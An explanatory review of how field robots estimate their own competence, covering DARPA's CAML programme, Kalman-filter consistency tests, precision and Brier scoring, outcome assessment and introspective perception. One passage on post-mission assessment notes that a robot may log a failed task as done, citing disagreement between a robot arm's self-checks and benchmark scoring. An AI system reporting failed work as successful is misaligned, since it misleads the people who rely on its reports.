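# Competency self-assessment in field robotics: what deployments have shown

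## What it means for a robot to judge its own competence

Competency self-assessment is a robot's estimate of whether it can complete a given task, to a given standard, under present conditions. Robots that work outdoors need some form of it because nobody can predict everything they will encounter. Underwater vehicles beneath sea ice, Mars rovers and driverless taxis all reach places where their software works badly, often with no person near enough to notice. With a usable estimate, a robot can slow down, stop, turn back or ask for help before it fails.

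Whether a robot is competent depends on the standard it is held to as well as the task. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues) defines a robot's proficiency by the probability and extent of success, the time allowed, the variations in the environment and the standards of the setting. A robot that can carry a box across a dry yard in five minutes may be unable to do it in two, or in snow, or without cracking the glass inside. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) adds that the standard should come from a user, a company policy or a design specification, not from the robot. A robot that set its own standard could rate itself competent by choosing an easier one.

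Fault detection is narrower than competency self-assessment because it checks only whether a part is broken, such as a motor that draws too much current or a camera that stops sending frames. A rover with healthy wheels can still sink in soft sand, and a robot with one dead camera out of six may still finish an easy delivery. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a study of ground robots at the University of Colorado Boulder, similarly points out that software monitoring a robot's "vitals" gives a snapshot of its condition but doesn't show whether damage will change the outcome of the task.

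Sensor uncertainty is narrower still, since it measures only how noisy one reading is. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot for drones, by default accepts satellite positions only if the receiver reports a horizontal error with a standard deviation below 3 metres. That is accurate enough for photographing a field but not for landing on a doorstep, so the figure helps in judging competence only when the task is known. Warnings of poor camera visibility, like those in Tesla's cars, also describe only the view, and how well the car can drive must be judged separately.

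On 31 January 2019, the US military's research agency, DARPA, announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning, a programme to build learning systems that continuously assess their own performance and report it to human teammates. In DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), the programme manager Jiangying Zhou gave the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car tells people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other is 99% accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times. If each car's accuracy was measured on those same runs, the second still looks better, because one error in about 100 runs is compatible with a true accuracy as low as roughly 94.5%, which is above the first car's 90%. But neither figure measures accuracy in that night's rain on that road, and recognising pedestrians is only part of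 driving.

DARPA's *CAML* page now lists the programme as complete. *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) brings together self-assessment methods that were spread across artificial intelligence, robotics and human factors research, and sorts them by type of algorithm. Test-based methods compare predictions with observations statistically, learning-based methods train a model of competence on examples, and knowledge-based methods reason from facts that experts have written down.

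### Before, during and after a mission

Suppose a rescue team sends a ground robot into a disaster area to look for survivors, while a remote supervisor watches the video and can take the controls. Before the robot leaves, its software can simulate the planned route many times and report that, say, nine runs in ten reach the far side within the time limit. An estimate is easiest to act on at this point, because the supervisor can still choose another route or another robot. But the forecast depends entirely on what the map contained when the simulations ran.

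If debris falls across the route, the forecast made before the run is out of date. An assessment during the run compares what the robot encounters with what its software predicted, and revises the odds of success while the supervisor can still take over. The software has real observations to work with at this stage, but much less time than it had before the run.

After the run, the team can compare the predicted time and result with the actual ones. This comes too late for this search, but it helps the team judge how far to trust the next prediction. Even an assessment made afterward can be wrong, because a robot may log a failed task as done. *ReSkill* (2026), which describes a self-improving robot arm, reports disagreement between the robot's self-checks and the scoring of the RoboDojo benchmark.

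### Four steps that all have to work

A robot cannot prevent a failure just by estimating its competence. It also has to choose a fallback, get an answer if it asked for one, and do all this before it is too late to act. If the estimate and each of these three other steps went right nine times in ten, independently of one another, the whole sequence would go right only about two times in three.

In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation*, Sun, Li and Tian (2026) trained a small model to predict when a robot arm's controller, π0.5, needed help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In 200 simulated episodes from October 2026, the arm asked for help in 61. The other 139 all succeeded, so the predictor missed no failures on this test. But the arm asked too often. When the researchers returned to the moments of first request and let it continue alone, it succeeded in 78% of trials.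 Astra immediately handed back control in 48 of the 61 episodes and acted in the other 13, five of which failed. Overall success rose from 191 episodes to 195, while average speed across all episodes fell from 8.25 actions a second to 2.58.

The fallback limits what any alarm can achieve. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved the complete state of a simulated arm at short intervals and restarted it from those points more than 128,000 times. One test condition produced 66 failures, and in only 14 of them did carrying on from any saved point have at least an even chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm freezes, lets go of whatever it is holding and backs off, raised that number to 34. In the other 32 failures, even a perfect alarm could not have given the arm an even chance from any saved point with either option. The same recovery script made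 matters worse in some other conditions.

A robot's self-assessment can also take too long to compute. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment*, a quick check of whether the world still matched the prediction took 0.003 seconds, but the full reassessment it triggered took 46 seconds on average. The task was a drive that should last no more than 60 seconds, and the experimenters stopped the clock during each reassessment. Standing still for 46 seconds is possible for a ground robot but not for a drone in wind. Some monitors, such as Sentinel in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), are designed to detect failures as they occur rather than predict them. That may be early enough for an arm that has dropped a block.

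### Where the estimate comes from

A robot can judge its competence using a model of the mission. The software simulates the task many times from the present state and compares the spread of results with the user's target, such as arrival within 60 seconds. If most simulated runs beat the target comfortably, confidence is high. This is called outcome assessment, and it is one of the factors in a framework for machine self-confidence that Israelsen and colleagues developed. It assesses the whole task before the robot starts. Its weakness is that the simulations leave out any hazard missing from the robot's model of the world.

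In introspective perception, engineers run the robot's vision software on recorded images, mark its errors using a better reference, and train a second model to predict such errors from the image alone. On a new image of wet leaves or low sun, the second model can indicate that the obstacle detector is likely to fail, even though the detector's own output shows nothing unusual. The same method works for whole tasks. Sun and colleagues restarted their robot arm several times from each of 5,055 saved states and trained a predictor to estimate the share of runs that succeeded. Both kinds of predictor learn from the failures in their training data, so they may miss unfamiliar kinds of failure.

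A robot that travels the same routes repeatedly can record where it failed or where a person had to step in, and lower its estimate of its competence when it returns to those places. It can do this without knowing why they cause trouble. Israelsen and colleagues point out that the record can also draw on the experience of other robots doing similar work. The same principle extends to skills. In *iAm.md* (2026), an AI agent wrote control code for a robot and turned failures into checks, which stayed in the code and ran again when the request changed. However, a record of places doesn't help on a first visit, and it becomes less accurate as a place changes.

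Consistency checks are the oldest and most common of these signals. The software predicts what a sensor should read and rejects the actual reading if it differs too much from the prediction. Such a check can also trigger a wider reassessment. The quick check in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment* adds up the probabilities of all events less likely than the one observed. If the total is near zero, the robot's model of the world no longer fits what it observes, and the software simulates the rest of the mission again.

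### The consistency test and its blind spot

Most navigation software applies the test inside a Kalman filter, the usual method for blending a prediction with noisy readings. For a single reading it is

d² = (reading − expected reading)² / S

where S is the variance that the software expects in the gap: the variance of the prediction plus the variance of the sensor's noise. The software uses the reading if d² stays below a threshold and discards it otherwise. The engineer Barak Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, gives the general form for several readings at once. If the model and the noise figures are right, d² follows a known distribution, the chi-square, and the designer can choose the threshold so that a set share of good readings passes. For one reading, a threshold of 3.84 passes 95% of them, and a threshold of 9, which corresponds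 to three standard deviations, passes 99.7%.

Suppose a drone's software predicts a height of 100 metres with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and the altimeter's noise has a standard deviation of 4 metres. S is then 9 + 16 = 25. A reading of 112 metres is 12 metres off, which gives 144 / 25, or about 5.8. This fails the stricter test but passes the looser one. Autopilots log this comparison as a ratio of the gap to its limit. *EKF2 Estimation System*, a manual page for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, lists ratios below 0.3 as typical for good sensors in flight and says the software rejects readings with a ratio above 1.

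The test cannot distinguish a bad sensor from a bad expectation. The reading equals the true height plus the sensor's error, and the expected reading equals the true height plus the prediction's error. Subtracting one from the other cancels the true height and leaves only the difference between the two errors. An altimeter that reads 50 metres too high therefore produces the same d² as a prediction that is 50 metres too low. A related statistic does measure the error in the estimate itself, but it requires the true state. According to *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023), engineers have that only in simulation or with an external reference system.

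Designers decide beforehand which measurements a robot should use when its sensors disagree. For example, when a drone climbs along a slope at constant height above the ground, its rangefinder shows no change while its accelerometers register a climb. Both instruments are working, but the software wrongly assumes that the ground is flat. If the disagreement lasts five seconds and the rangefinder is the only active source of height, the PX4 autopilot resets its height estimate to match the rangefinder. If other sources are active, it marks the rangefinder as faulty.

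PX4 has two modes that respond differently when an operator switches on satellite positioning in mid-flight. In the default mode, the drone adopts the new position, so a false signal leaves it with the wrong location, which PX4's documentation calls potentially dangerous. The other mode rejects the false signal, but it also labels a true signal as faulty if the drone's own estimate has drifted too far. The Japanese company ispace reports the same kind of error in its lunar lander, whose software discarded correct altitude readings after the lander crossed a crater rim about 3 kilometres high.

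When two sensors disagree, a third helps to identify the faulty one. PX4 can run several filters at once, each on a different combination of sensors, and select the most consistent one. This isolates a single bad sensor, but it does not protect against a wrong assumption about the ground that all the filters share.

Careless tuning also makes the test gradually reject more valid readings, even if the original model was perfect. The test removes readings with large gaps, so the accepted readings have a smaller spread than the full set. Software that re-estimates sensor noise from the accepted readings alone therefore arrives at too low a figure, as Or shows. This shrinks S and tightens the test.

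### Keeping score

A monitor can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure that the robot did not predict or notice in time. A false alarm is a warning, stop or request for help when the robot would have succeeded without it. Recall is the share of failures that the monitor catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are not false.

When failures are rare, a monitor can catch most of them and still raise more false alarms than correct ones. If 20 of 1,000 missions fail, a monitor that catches 90% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other missions will produce 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

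| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission would fail | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Mission would succeed | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The monitor detects 18 of the 20 failures in 1,000 missions, a recall of 90%, but only 18 of its 67 alarms are real, a precision of 27%. A supervisor who answers every alarm will find nothing wrong nearly three times in four. If the robot moves to terrain where 200 missions in 1,000 fail, and the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, it will raise 180 true alarms and 40 false ones, and its precision will rise to 82%. Precision therefore means little without the failure rate. Accuracy is a worse guide, because on the original terrain this monitor is right on 94.9% of missions, while one that never raises an alarm is right on 98%.

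Whether 27% is good enough depends on the consequences of failures and false alarms. Acting on the alarms is worthwhile if the benefit of catching 18 failures exceeds the harm of 49 needless interventions, so each catch must be worth at least 2.7 times a false alarm. That is a low bar for an underwater vehicle, where a catch may save the whole vehicle and a false alarm wastes a day at sea, but it can be a high bar for a tabletop robot. In simulations by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, a failure only used up the remaining time in a run. They calculated that even an ideal detector, which spots every failure immediately, could raise false alarms on only 2.0% to 3.3% of good runs before needless resets outweighed the time saved. Their real monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on conventional measures of detection and timing, but none of 15 did better than never intervening when judged by net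 benefit. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* warns that adding a second detector and acting on an alarm from either one can, in the worst case, raise the risk of false alarms.

Some robots report a probability of success instead of raising an alarm. These probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the tasks rated 80% should succeed. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell good missions from bad ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of success and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a perfect score is zero. A robot that states 98% before every one of the 1,000 missions is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.0196, which looks excellent but does not indicate which 20 will fail. If the monitor in the table gave the correct probability of success both when it raised an alarm and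 when it stayed silent, the score would improve only to about 0.0152. When failures are rare, a low Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a robot can foresee them. As Israelsen and colleagues stress, a low score also does not show that the robot is good at the task, since a robot that correctly forecasts its own constant failure scores well too.

DARPA asked its research teams for a wider set of measures. According to Israelsen and colleagues, these covered whether the assessment captures every influence on competence, gets the effect of each one right, and predicts the level of competence accurately, and whether the robot then holds to that level. The measures applied to robots that did not use the reports to improve their own performance. That condition makes the scoring less ambiguous, because once a robot stops on an alarm, nobody can see whether it would have failed, and the mission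 cannot be placed with certainty in either the first or the second row of the table.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Simulation gets around that problem, because researchers can restore the moment of the alarm and let the robot continue. It also gives them the true state of the world and as many failures as they want. But it omits any real-world conditions its designers didn't model. *ReSkill* ran the same eight tasks in a simulated copy of the scene and on a real arm, and success fell from 90% in simulation to 77.5% on the arm. A competence estimate tuned on the simulated results would be overconfident on the real arm.

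Experiments on physical robots involve real friction, lighting and sensor noise, and in a laboratory researchers can still measure what happened independently of the robot. In the live tests of *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a motion-capture system tracked the robot's position while it drove over sandbags or met a cardboard box in its path. Twenty runs per condition were enough to show that the self-assessment reacts to surprises, but too few to estimate its accuracy precisely. With 20 failures, a measured recall of 90% would still be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

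A field trial exposes the robot to weather and terrain that nobody arranged, so it reveals kinds of failure that nobody foresaw. But the team usually chooses the site and stays close enough to intervene, so it sees few complete failures and has to guess how some of the runs it interrupted would have ended.

Mission logs cover years and thousands of hours of operation. They are the best source for how often a fleet's robots fail and how often they stop themselves, and precision can't be interpreted without these base rates. However, the logs contain only what the software or the operator recorded, and they rarely include proof that a stop was necessary.

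There is no better source on the causes of a miss than an accident inquiry, which can reconstruct a single miss second by second: what the sensors read, what the software predicted, which rule it used to choose between them, and what the fallback did next. But inquiries can't show how often misses happen, because nobody opens one into a mission on which the robot's estimate was right.

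## Simulation studies of robots that predict their own mission outcomes

Israelsen and colleagues' framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, divides a robot's confidence into five factors. In their running example, a driverless truck must carry doughnuts through a road network without being caught by a motorcycle gang. A supervisor who knows little about the software decides whether to send the truck.

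| Factor | What it assesses | How the truck could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome | Whether the plan's likely results meet the user's target | The map has too few escape routes |
| Solver quality | Whether the planning software found a good enough plan | It looked only a few moves ahead |
| Model and data validity | Whether the robot's model matches the real world | The gang rides faster than the model assumes |
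| Alignment with user intent | Whether the software pursues what the user wants | It saves time when the user cared more about the doughnuts |
| Past performance | How similar missions went before | Other trucks on these roads were caught |

Israelsen and colleagues worked out detailed calculations for only two of the five factors, expected outcome and solver quality. They offer proposals for the other three. They know of no method, for instance, that can check whether a robot's description of a task includes everything its user cares about.

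Solver quality compares the truck's planner with a slower, more thorough one that engineers trust. The score runs from 0 to 2, with 1 meaning that the two planners do equally well. The researchers ran the thorough planner in advance on 341 random road networks and trained neural networks to predict how well it would do on new ones. A planner that searched nine moves ahead did well on a map with 13 junctions, but planners of similar depth did badly on a map with 45, where one that searched a single move ahead still scored 0.83. The researchers suspect that the planners of intermediate depth detected enough danger to make the truck hesitate and lose time.

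A bad plan can also make an easy task look impossible. In one test, the planner stopped before it had finished its calculations, and every simulated run ended below the target. The expected-outcome score was −1, the lowest possible, on a map where a finished plan did well. The score was accurate for the unfinished plan, but a supervisor could easily have blamed the roads. Expected outcome is therefore hard to interpret without solver quality, and both depend on the robot having an accurate model of the world.

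### From simulated runs to a score

Outcome assessment, the calculation behind the expected-outcome factor, measures how far each simulated result lands above or below the user's target. It then adds up the surpluses and the shortfalls separately, weighting each by how often it occurred:

UPM = sum of (z − t) × p(z), over results above the target

LPM = sum of (t − z) × p(z), over results below the target

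Here z is a result, t is the target and p(z) is the share of runs that ended in z. The names stand for upper and lower partial moment, measures that analysts also use to judge investments. The score is

score = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

The published version adds an exponent, equal to 1 in the formula above, that controls how sharply the score changes around zero. The score is +1 if every run beats the target, because LPM is then zero, and −1 if every run falls short.

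Suppose a mission is equally likely to end 25 points above the target or 5 points below it. UPM is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 and LPM is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the score is 10 / 15, or about 0.67. The robot misses its target half the time but still scores well above zero because the formula counts the size of a surplus as well as its frequency. The score is therefore not a probability of success.

The formula can also give very different risks the same score. A mission with a 99% chance of ending 5 points above the target and a 1% chance of ending 99 points below it has a UPM of 4.95 and an LPM of 0.99, which again gives 0.67. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and describe an alternative that ignores the margins and compares only the shares of runs on each side of the target. The score then becomes twice the probability of success minus one, so the even bet scores 0 and the mission with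 the rare large loss scores 0.98. However, this score doesn't reflect the size of that loss.

### A simulated aircraft in calm air and in wind

*Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) applied outcome assessment to a fixed-wing drone with a wingspan of 2.6 metres, simulated in the robot simulator Gazebo. In each 60-second mission, the drone had to pass within 25 metres of as many of six targets as it could. A neural network trained on 40,000 one-minute flights with random control movements predicted how the drone would respond to its controls, and the flight software used these predictions to replan every second. The researchers simulated 25 missions in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of 7.07 metres a second.

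Earlier versions of outcome assessment measured results in the reward points that planning software tries to maximise. Few users know what a given number of points means, and engineers can rescale the points without changing what the robot does. In the aircraft study, users could instead ask whether the drone would visit at least three targets, or land with 40% of its battery left. The software ranked the possible results and counted how many steps each run finished above or below the result the user specified. A run that matched it exactly counted as one step above, since it would otherwise have added nothing to the score.

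Suppose the aircraft makes 25 windy runs and visits four targets in 3 runs, three targets in 11, two targets in 7, one target in 3 and none in 1. These counts are invented, but their average and spread are close to those in the study. For a goal of three targets, the surplus is 3 × 2 + 11 × 1 = 17 and the shortfall is 7 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 16. The score is (17 − 16) / (17 + 16), or about 0.03. For a goal of four targets, the surplus falls to 3, the shortfall rises to 38 and the score drops to −0.85.

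The researchers propose showing supervisors a word instead of the number. Scores above 0.5 would be shown as "very good" and scores below −0.5 as "very bad". Scores between −0.2 and 0.2 mean an even chance.

| | Calm air | Wind of 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left, average (standard deviation) | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |
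| Confidence: at least 40% battery left | Very good | Very bad |
| Confidence: first target within 20 s | Very good | Very good |
| Confidence: at least three targets | Very good | Even chance |
| Confidence: at least four targets | Very bad | Very bad |

The wind hardly changed the aircraft's average time to the first target but doubled the spread of times. On some runs the wind got the aircraft there sooner, and on others the aircraft arrived only in the last few seconds. The average alone would not show this variation, which is a good reason to score the whole set of results.

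However, the labels can overstate the chance of success. The researchers define "very good" as a high certainty of success. If the battery results in calm air followed a bell curve with the reported average and spread, the aircraft would finish with at least 40% of its battery on only about 70% of missions. The score for that target would still be about 0.6, which earns the label "very good". The scores are also based on only 25 runs. When all 25 meet a target, the score is a perfect +1, but the true success rate could be as low as about 86%.

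The researchers did not test these predictions in real flights. The same simulator supplied the training flights and the 50 missions, and the researchers did not check the scores against a separate set of results. The study therefore shows that the scores respond sensibly when wind makes the task harder, but not how often a mission rated "very good" would succeed in real flight.

Each assessment took an average of 46.7 seconds on a laptop. Nearly all of that time went to simulation, and comparing the results with the target took only about half a millisecond. Computing time grows with the number of runs and the length of the mission, so 25 simulations of an hour-long flight would take about 47 minutes at the same rate. That may be acceptable the evening before a flight, but it is too slow for use during the flight.

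Conlon and colleagues give several reasons why live aircraft are harder. Changing weather, new orders or other aircraft nearby can make a forecast out of date after take-off. A fixed-wing aircraft must keep moving to stay in the air, so it can't stop while its software computes a new forecast. Reusing earlier simulated runs would save time, but a change in conditions may make them useless. It is also unclear how to present the scores to someone supervising a fast aircraft.

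### A vision system that predicts its own errors

DARPA, which helped fund the aircraft study, also ran its own competency programme, in which a team at BAE Systems worked on a narrower skill, estimating the distance to obstacles from camera images. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) reports results from the programme's second year. The team used a simulated self-driving car. It planned to extend the method to swarms of drones but had not yet done so.

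The team generated 80,000 images in Gazebo, with conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained an image network on half of them. The network was based on AlexNet, a 2012 design, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current vision software. A second system learned which conditions affected the network's performance. Given a new image, it predicted how well the network would perform and which of several internal patterns of activity, or "strategies", the network would use. If a pattern normally seen only in sunshine appeared in the dark, the network was probably processing the image incorrectly.

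The system scored above 95% on coverage, DARPA's measure of whether it identifies the conditions that affect its competence. Conditions such as mud on the lens could lower that score only if the simulator included them.

Correctness, the share of trials in which the system predicted the right strategy, was 90%. It does not measure how many distances the network estimated correctly. When the system could give a range of likely strategies instead of a single one, correctness rose to 100%, partly because that is an easier task. Fidelity, which measures how often performance falls within the predicted band, was 80% for a simple summary of conditions and 99% when the system used all the detail it had learned. For reliability, Planer and Sierchio give an example of a requirement, detecting 99% of obstacles in time when it is sunny, but no overall result.

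### Erratic steering as a warning

A robot can also monitor its own behaviour for signs of trouble without forecasting the mission's outcome. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) tested whether erratic steering comes before danger. They simulated about 5,000 flights by a drone running the PX4 autopilot and its obstacle-avoidance software, while a search program rearranged two boxes to make the route harder.

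Three of the researchers then labelled 731 of the flights by eye. They marked a flight as unsafe if the drone came within a metre of a box, or within three metres on a risky path, and as uncertain if the drone's movements became erratic or inconsistent. In the set of flights generated by searching for varied situations, 64% of the unsafe flights showed uncertainty and 50% of the uncertain flights were unsafe. In the set generated by searching mainly for danger, the figures were 89% and 74% respectively.

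The team's detector, Superialist, uses a single signal, the heading that the avoidance software sets for the drone. A neural network learns to compress and reconstruct five-second stretches of heading from trouble-free flights. If it reconstructs new stretches badly several times in a row, the detector raises an alarm. Measured against the human labels for uncertainty, Superialist had a precision of at least 90% and a recall of at least 84%. It was worse at predicting danger.

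| | Varied flights | Danger-seeking flights |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe flights with an alarm | 13 of 25 | 120 of 138 |
| Safe flights with an alarm | 17 of 164 | 42 of 404 |
| Recall | 52% | 87% |
| Precision | 43% | 74% |

In the varied set, the first alarm came an average of 50 seconds before the drone got within a metre of a box. The average was 42 seconds in the other set, and either gives a pilot plenty of time to take over.

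The detector raised a false alarm on about 10% of safe flights in both sets. Its precision looks respectable partly because the search program made unsafe flights common. If only one flight in 100 were unsafe, and recall and the false-alarm rate were the same as in the danger-seeking set, about one alarm in 13 would be real. Ordinary flights would probably cause fewer false alarms, but Khatiri and colleagues did not measure how many.

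In 24 of the 163 unsafe flights, the researchers saw no significant uncertainty. The avoidance software settled on a bad path, and the drone followed it steadily and flew too close to a box. Even a perfect detector of erratic steering would miss these flights. The simulations also had no wind or moving obstacles, and the team has not yet tested Superialist on a real drone.

### Where to set the threshold

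Whatever method a robot uses to measure its uncertainty, someone has to set the threshold for how much is too much. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) compared the effect of that threshold with the effect of the method. They used neural networks that recognise human activities from video and wearable sensors, and scored each network's uncertainty in seven ways, from simple arithmetic on its output probabilities to comparing the answers of several networks.

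On a set of first-person videos, the network was wrong 36.5% of the time. When Gaus and colleagues let it act only on the tenth of cases where it was most confident, its error rate in those cases fell to 19.9%. Switching between two of the scoring methods changed its accuracy by less than 0.5%. Comparing these two effects is somewhat unfair, because under the strict threshold the network also hands over nine in ten decisions. A fairer test is whether a better scoring method reduces errors at the same level of autonomy. Gaus and colleagues also ran this test, and the network acted on almost the same cases with all seven methods.

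They then connected the network to a simulated robot that had to go left, right or straight on through a narrow passage. As they adjusted the threshold to let the robot act on its own more often, its collision rate rose from 7% to 35%. With autonomy held at about 40%, four of the scoring methods produced very similar collision rates. The link between the videos and the robot was artificial, since the researchers assigned the seven activities to the three manoeuvres by a fixed arithmetic rule. The collision rates therefore illustrate the trade-off but don't predict how a real robot would perform. Costs and collisions also rose substantially when the robot's fallback under uncertainty was to drive straight on instead of waiting safely.

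The researchers suggest choosing the threshold that minimises expected cost:

cost = (cost of an error × error rate × share of cases acted on) + (cost of handing over × share handed over)

With the figures for the first-person videos, always acting gives an expected loss of 0.365 times the loss from an error. Acting on only the most confident tenth gives an expected loss of 0.0199 times the loss from an error, plus 0.9 times the loss from a handover. The strict threshold is therefore better than always acting once an error is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a handover. A threshold between the two may be better still. The formula also assumes that the fallback never fails, which is risky, as the robot that drove straight on shows.

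A network's uncertainty is a reliable guide to which of its answers are wrong only once the network is reasonably good at its task. Gaus and colleagues trained weaker versions on less data and found that the minimum accuracy needed was about 33% on one set of activities, 58% on another and 70% on the third, so a designer cannot assume that the threshold for one task applies to another.

### When the robot's model is wrong

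In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) studied expected outcome and solver quality, assuming that the robot's model describes the task perfectly.

The aircraft study shows what could happen when that assumption fails, although it did not test this case directly. Suppose the software simulates the calm air forecast by a weather report, but the aircraft meets a wind of 7 metres a second. The supervisor would see "very good" for visiting three targets, when the windy simulations give an even chance. The rating for landing with 40% of the battery left would also be "very good", when it should be "very bad". Running 25,000 simulations instead of 25 would make the forecast more precise, but it would still be wrong because every simulation would assume calm air.

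Scoring the forecasts against real missions would reveal the error. In the invented counts used earlier, the aircraft visits at least three targets on 14 of 25 windy missions. Software that predicted success with certainty every time would get a Brier score of 0.44, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting a 50% chance. But the supervisor would learn of the error only after several failed flights.

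Israelsen and colleagues compare the problem to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at a job overrate themselves because they lack the knowledge to judge their own work. Having the user set the target doesn't solve this, because the robot still uses its own model of the task to simulate the results it compares with that target.

One partial remedy is to estimate where the model lacks data. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (2022) forecasts results with a world model that the robot learns from data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (Acharya and Russell, 2022) uses a group of such models. If all the models predict that results will vary widely, the task itself is probably unpredictable. If their predictions differ from one another, the models probably had too little relevant data, and the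 forecast deserves less trust. This helps only when missing knowledge makes the predictions differ. Models that all learned from a simulator without gusts can make similar predictions that are all wrong for a gusty day.

Confidence can even rise in unfamiliar situations. Gaus and colleagues left some activities out of the training data and then showed them to the network. On the first-person videos, its average confidence was 73.8% for the new activities and 66.3% for the familiar ones. The researchers think the network mistook the new activities for similar ones in its training data. If the robot had acted only when this score passed a threshold, it would have acted more readily on the new activities than on the familiar ones.

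The model-validity factor is meant to catch such errors by comparing the model with what happened. For the delivery truck, the software would calculate how probable the recorded movements of the truck and the gang were under its model, and lower its confidence if they were very improbable. But those records don't exist before the first delivery on a new road network. Once the robot is moving, it can compare its predictions with events as they happen, as the ground robots at Boulder did when a surprise triggered new simulations, but by then the supervisor has already sent it.

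## Experiments on physical robots that check each prediction against the outcome

A physical robot's results don't depend on its software's model of the world. Scoring a prediction against them requires a record of what happened, which can be harder to get than the prediction. Experimenters have used a second sensor, people who step in when something goes wrong, and counts of dropped parcels. Much of what an experiment can show depends on how reliable the record is and how many outcomes it includes.

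### A second sensor that labels the first one's errors

Introspective perception needs many examples of errors by a robot's vision software, and labeling them by hand would be slow. Rabiee and Biswas (2019) automated the labeling in *IVOA*. Their robot, a small wheeled Clearpath Jackal, detected obstacles with a pair of ordinary cameras, estimating distance by comparing the two views of the same scene. For training, the researchers added a Kinect, an infrared depth camera, and treated its readings as correct.

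For each pair of images, the training software lays a grid of points over the ground ahead. At each point it checks whether the surrounding 10 centimetres are free of obstacles, first with the stereo cameras and then with the Kinect. It then compares the two results and gives the point one of four labels.

| Kinect | Stereo cameras | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | Correct, no obstacle |
| Clear | Obstacle | False obstacle |
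| Obstacle | Clear | Missed obstacle |
| Obstacle | Obstacle | Correct, obstacle |

The software then stores the image patch around that point with the label. A neural network learns to predict the label from the patch alone. After training, the robot no longer needs the Kinect, and engineers can copy the network to robots that never had one. The separate labels are useful because a missed obstacle can cause a collision, while a false detection only causes a needless stop or detour.

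Rabiee and Biswas drove the robot by joystick for more than 1.4 km, through several buildings and over wet and dry asphalt, concrete and tile, collecting about 6 million image patches. They tested the network on drives not used in training. To estimate its uncertainty, they ran it 20 times on each patch, with different units switched off at random, and measured how much its answers varied. When they dropped the least certain 30% of cases, accuracy on the rest was over 96%, which was 6% higher than with every case included. The most common causes of error were reflections, glare and the dark edges at the foot of walls.

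The accuracy figure is an average over the four labels, so the network could not have reached it just by predicting the most common one. But it doesn't measure the precision of the warnings on an ordinary drive. Neighbouring patches show nearly the same scene, so the 6 million patches contain far fewer separate situations. A person drove the robot, so it never acted on a prediction.

The Kinect limits what the network can learn. When both sensors make the same mistake, the software labels the result as correct. Sunlight interferes with the Kinect's infrared camera, so the researchers could collect outdoor data only when there was little sun. The training set therefore has no images taken in strong sunlight, which can also saturate an ordinary camera. Laser scanners would avoid this problem but cost more.

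*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) later applied the method to distance estimation and to software that works out a robot's position from camera images. It reports that the method led to fewer failures from perception errors and took much less computation than the usual ways of estimating a deep network's uncertainty.

### From bad images to better routes

A robot can misjudge the distance to a wall at the far end of a hall and still finish its task, but if it misjudges the distance to a smooth white box in its path, it may hit the box. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021) trained a further stage to distinguish harmless errors from those likely to cause failure. The introspective network first selects the image patches where the distance estimate is probably wrong. The new stage receives only those patches,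 in their original positions on an otherwise blank image, and estimates the probability that the robot is about to fail.

The study distinguishes two kinds of navigation failure. In a catastrophic failure, such as a collision, the robot can't complete the task even with help. In a non-catastrophic one, such as stopping for an obstacle that isn't there, the robot can continue once someone intervenes. Training has two stages because navigation failures are rare. The first stage learns from perception errors, which a depth camera can label automatically in any number. The few recorded failures are needed only for the second stage, which learns which of those errors are dangerous.

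The route planner works on a map of places joined by stretches of path. Each stretch has an expected travel time and a probability for each kind of failure, and the planner looks for the route with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of recovering from failures. As the robot travels, the software updates each probability using log odds, where the log odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)):

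new log odds = log odds from the latest image + previous log odds − prior log odds

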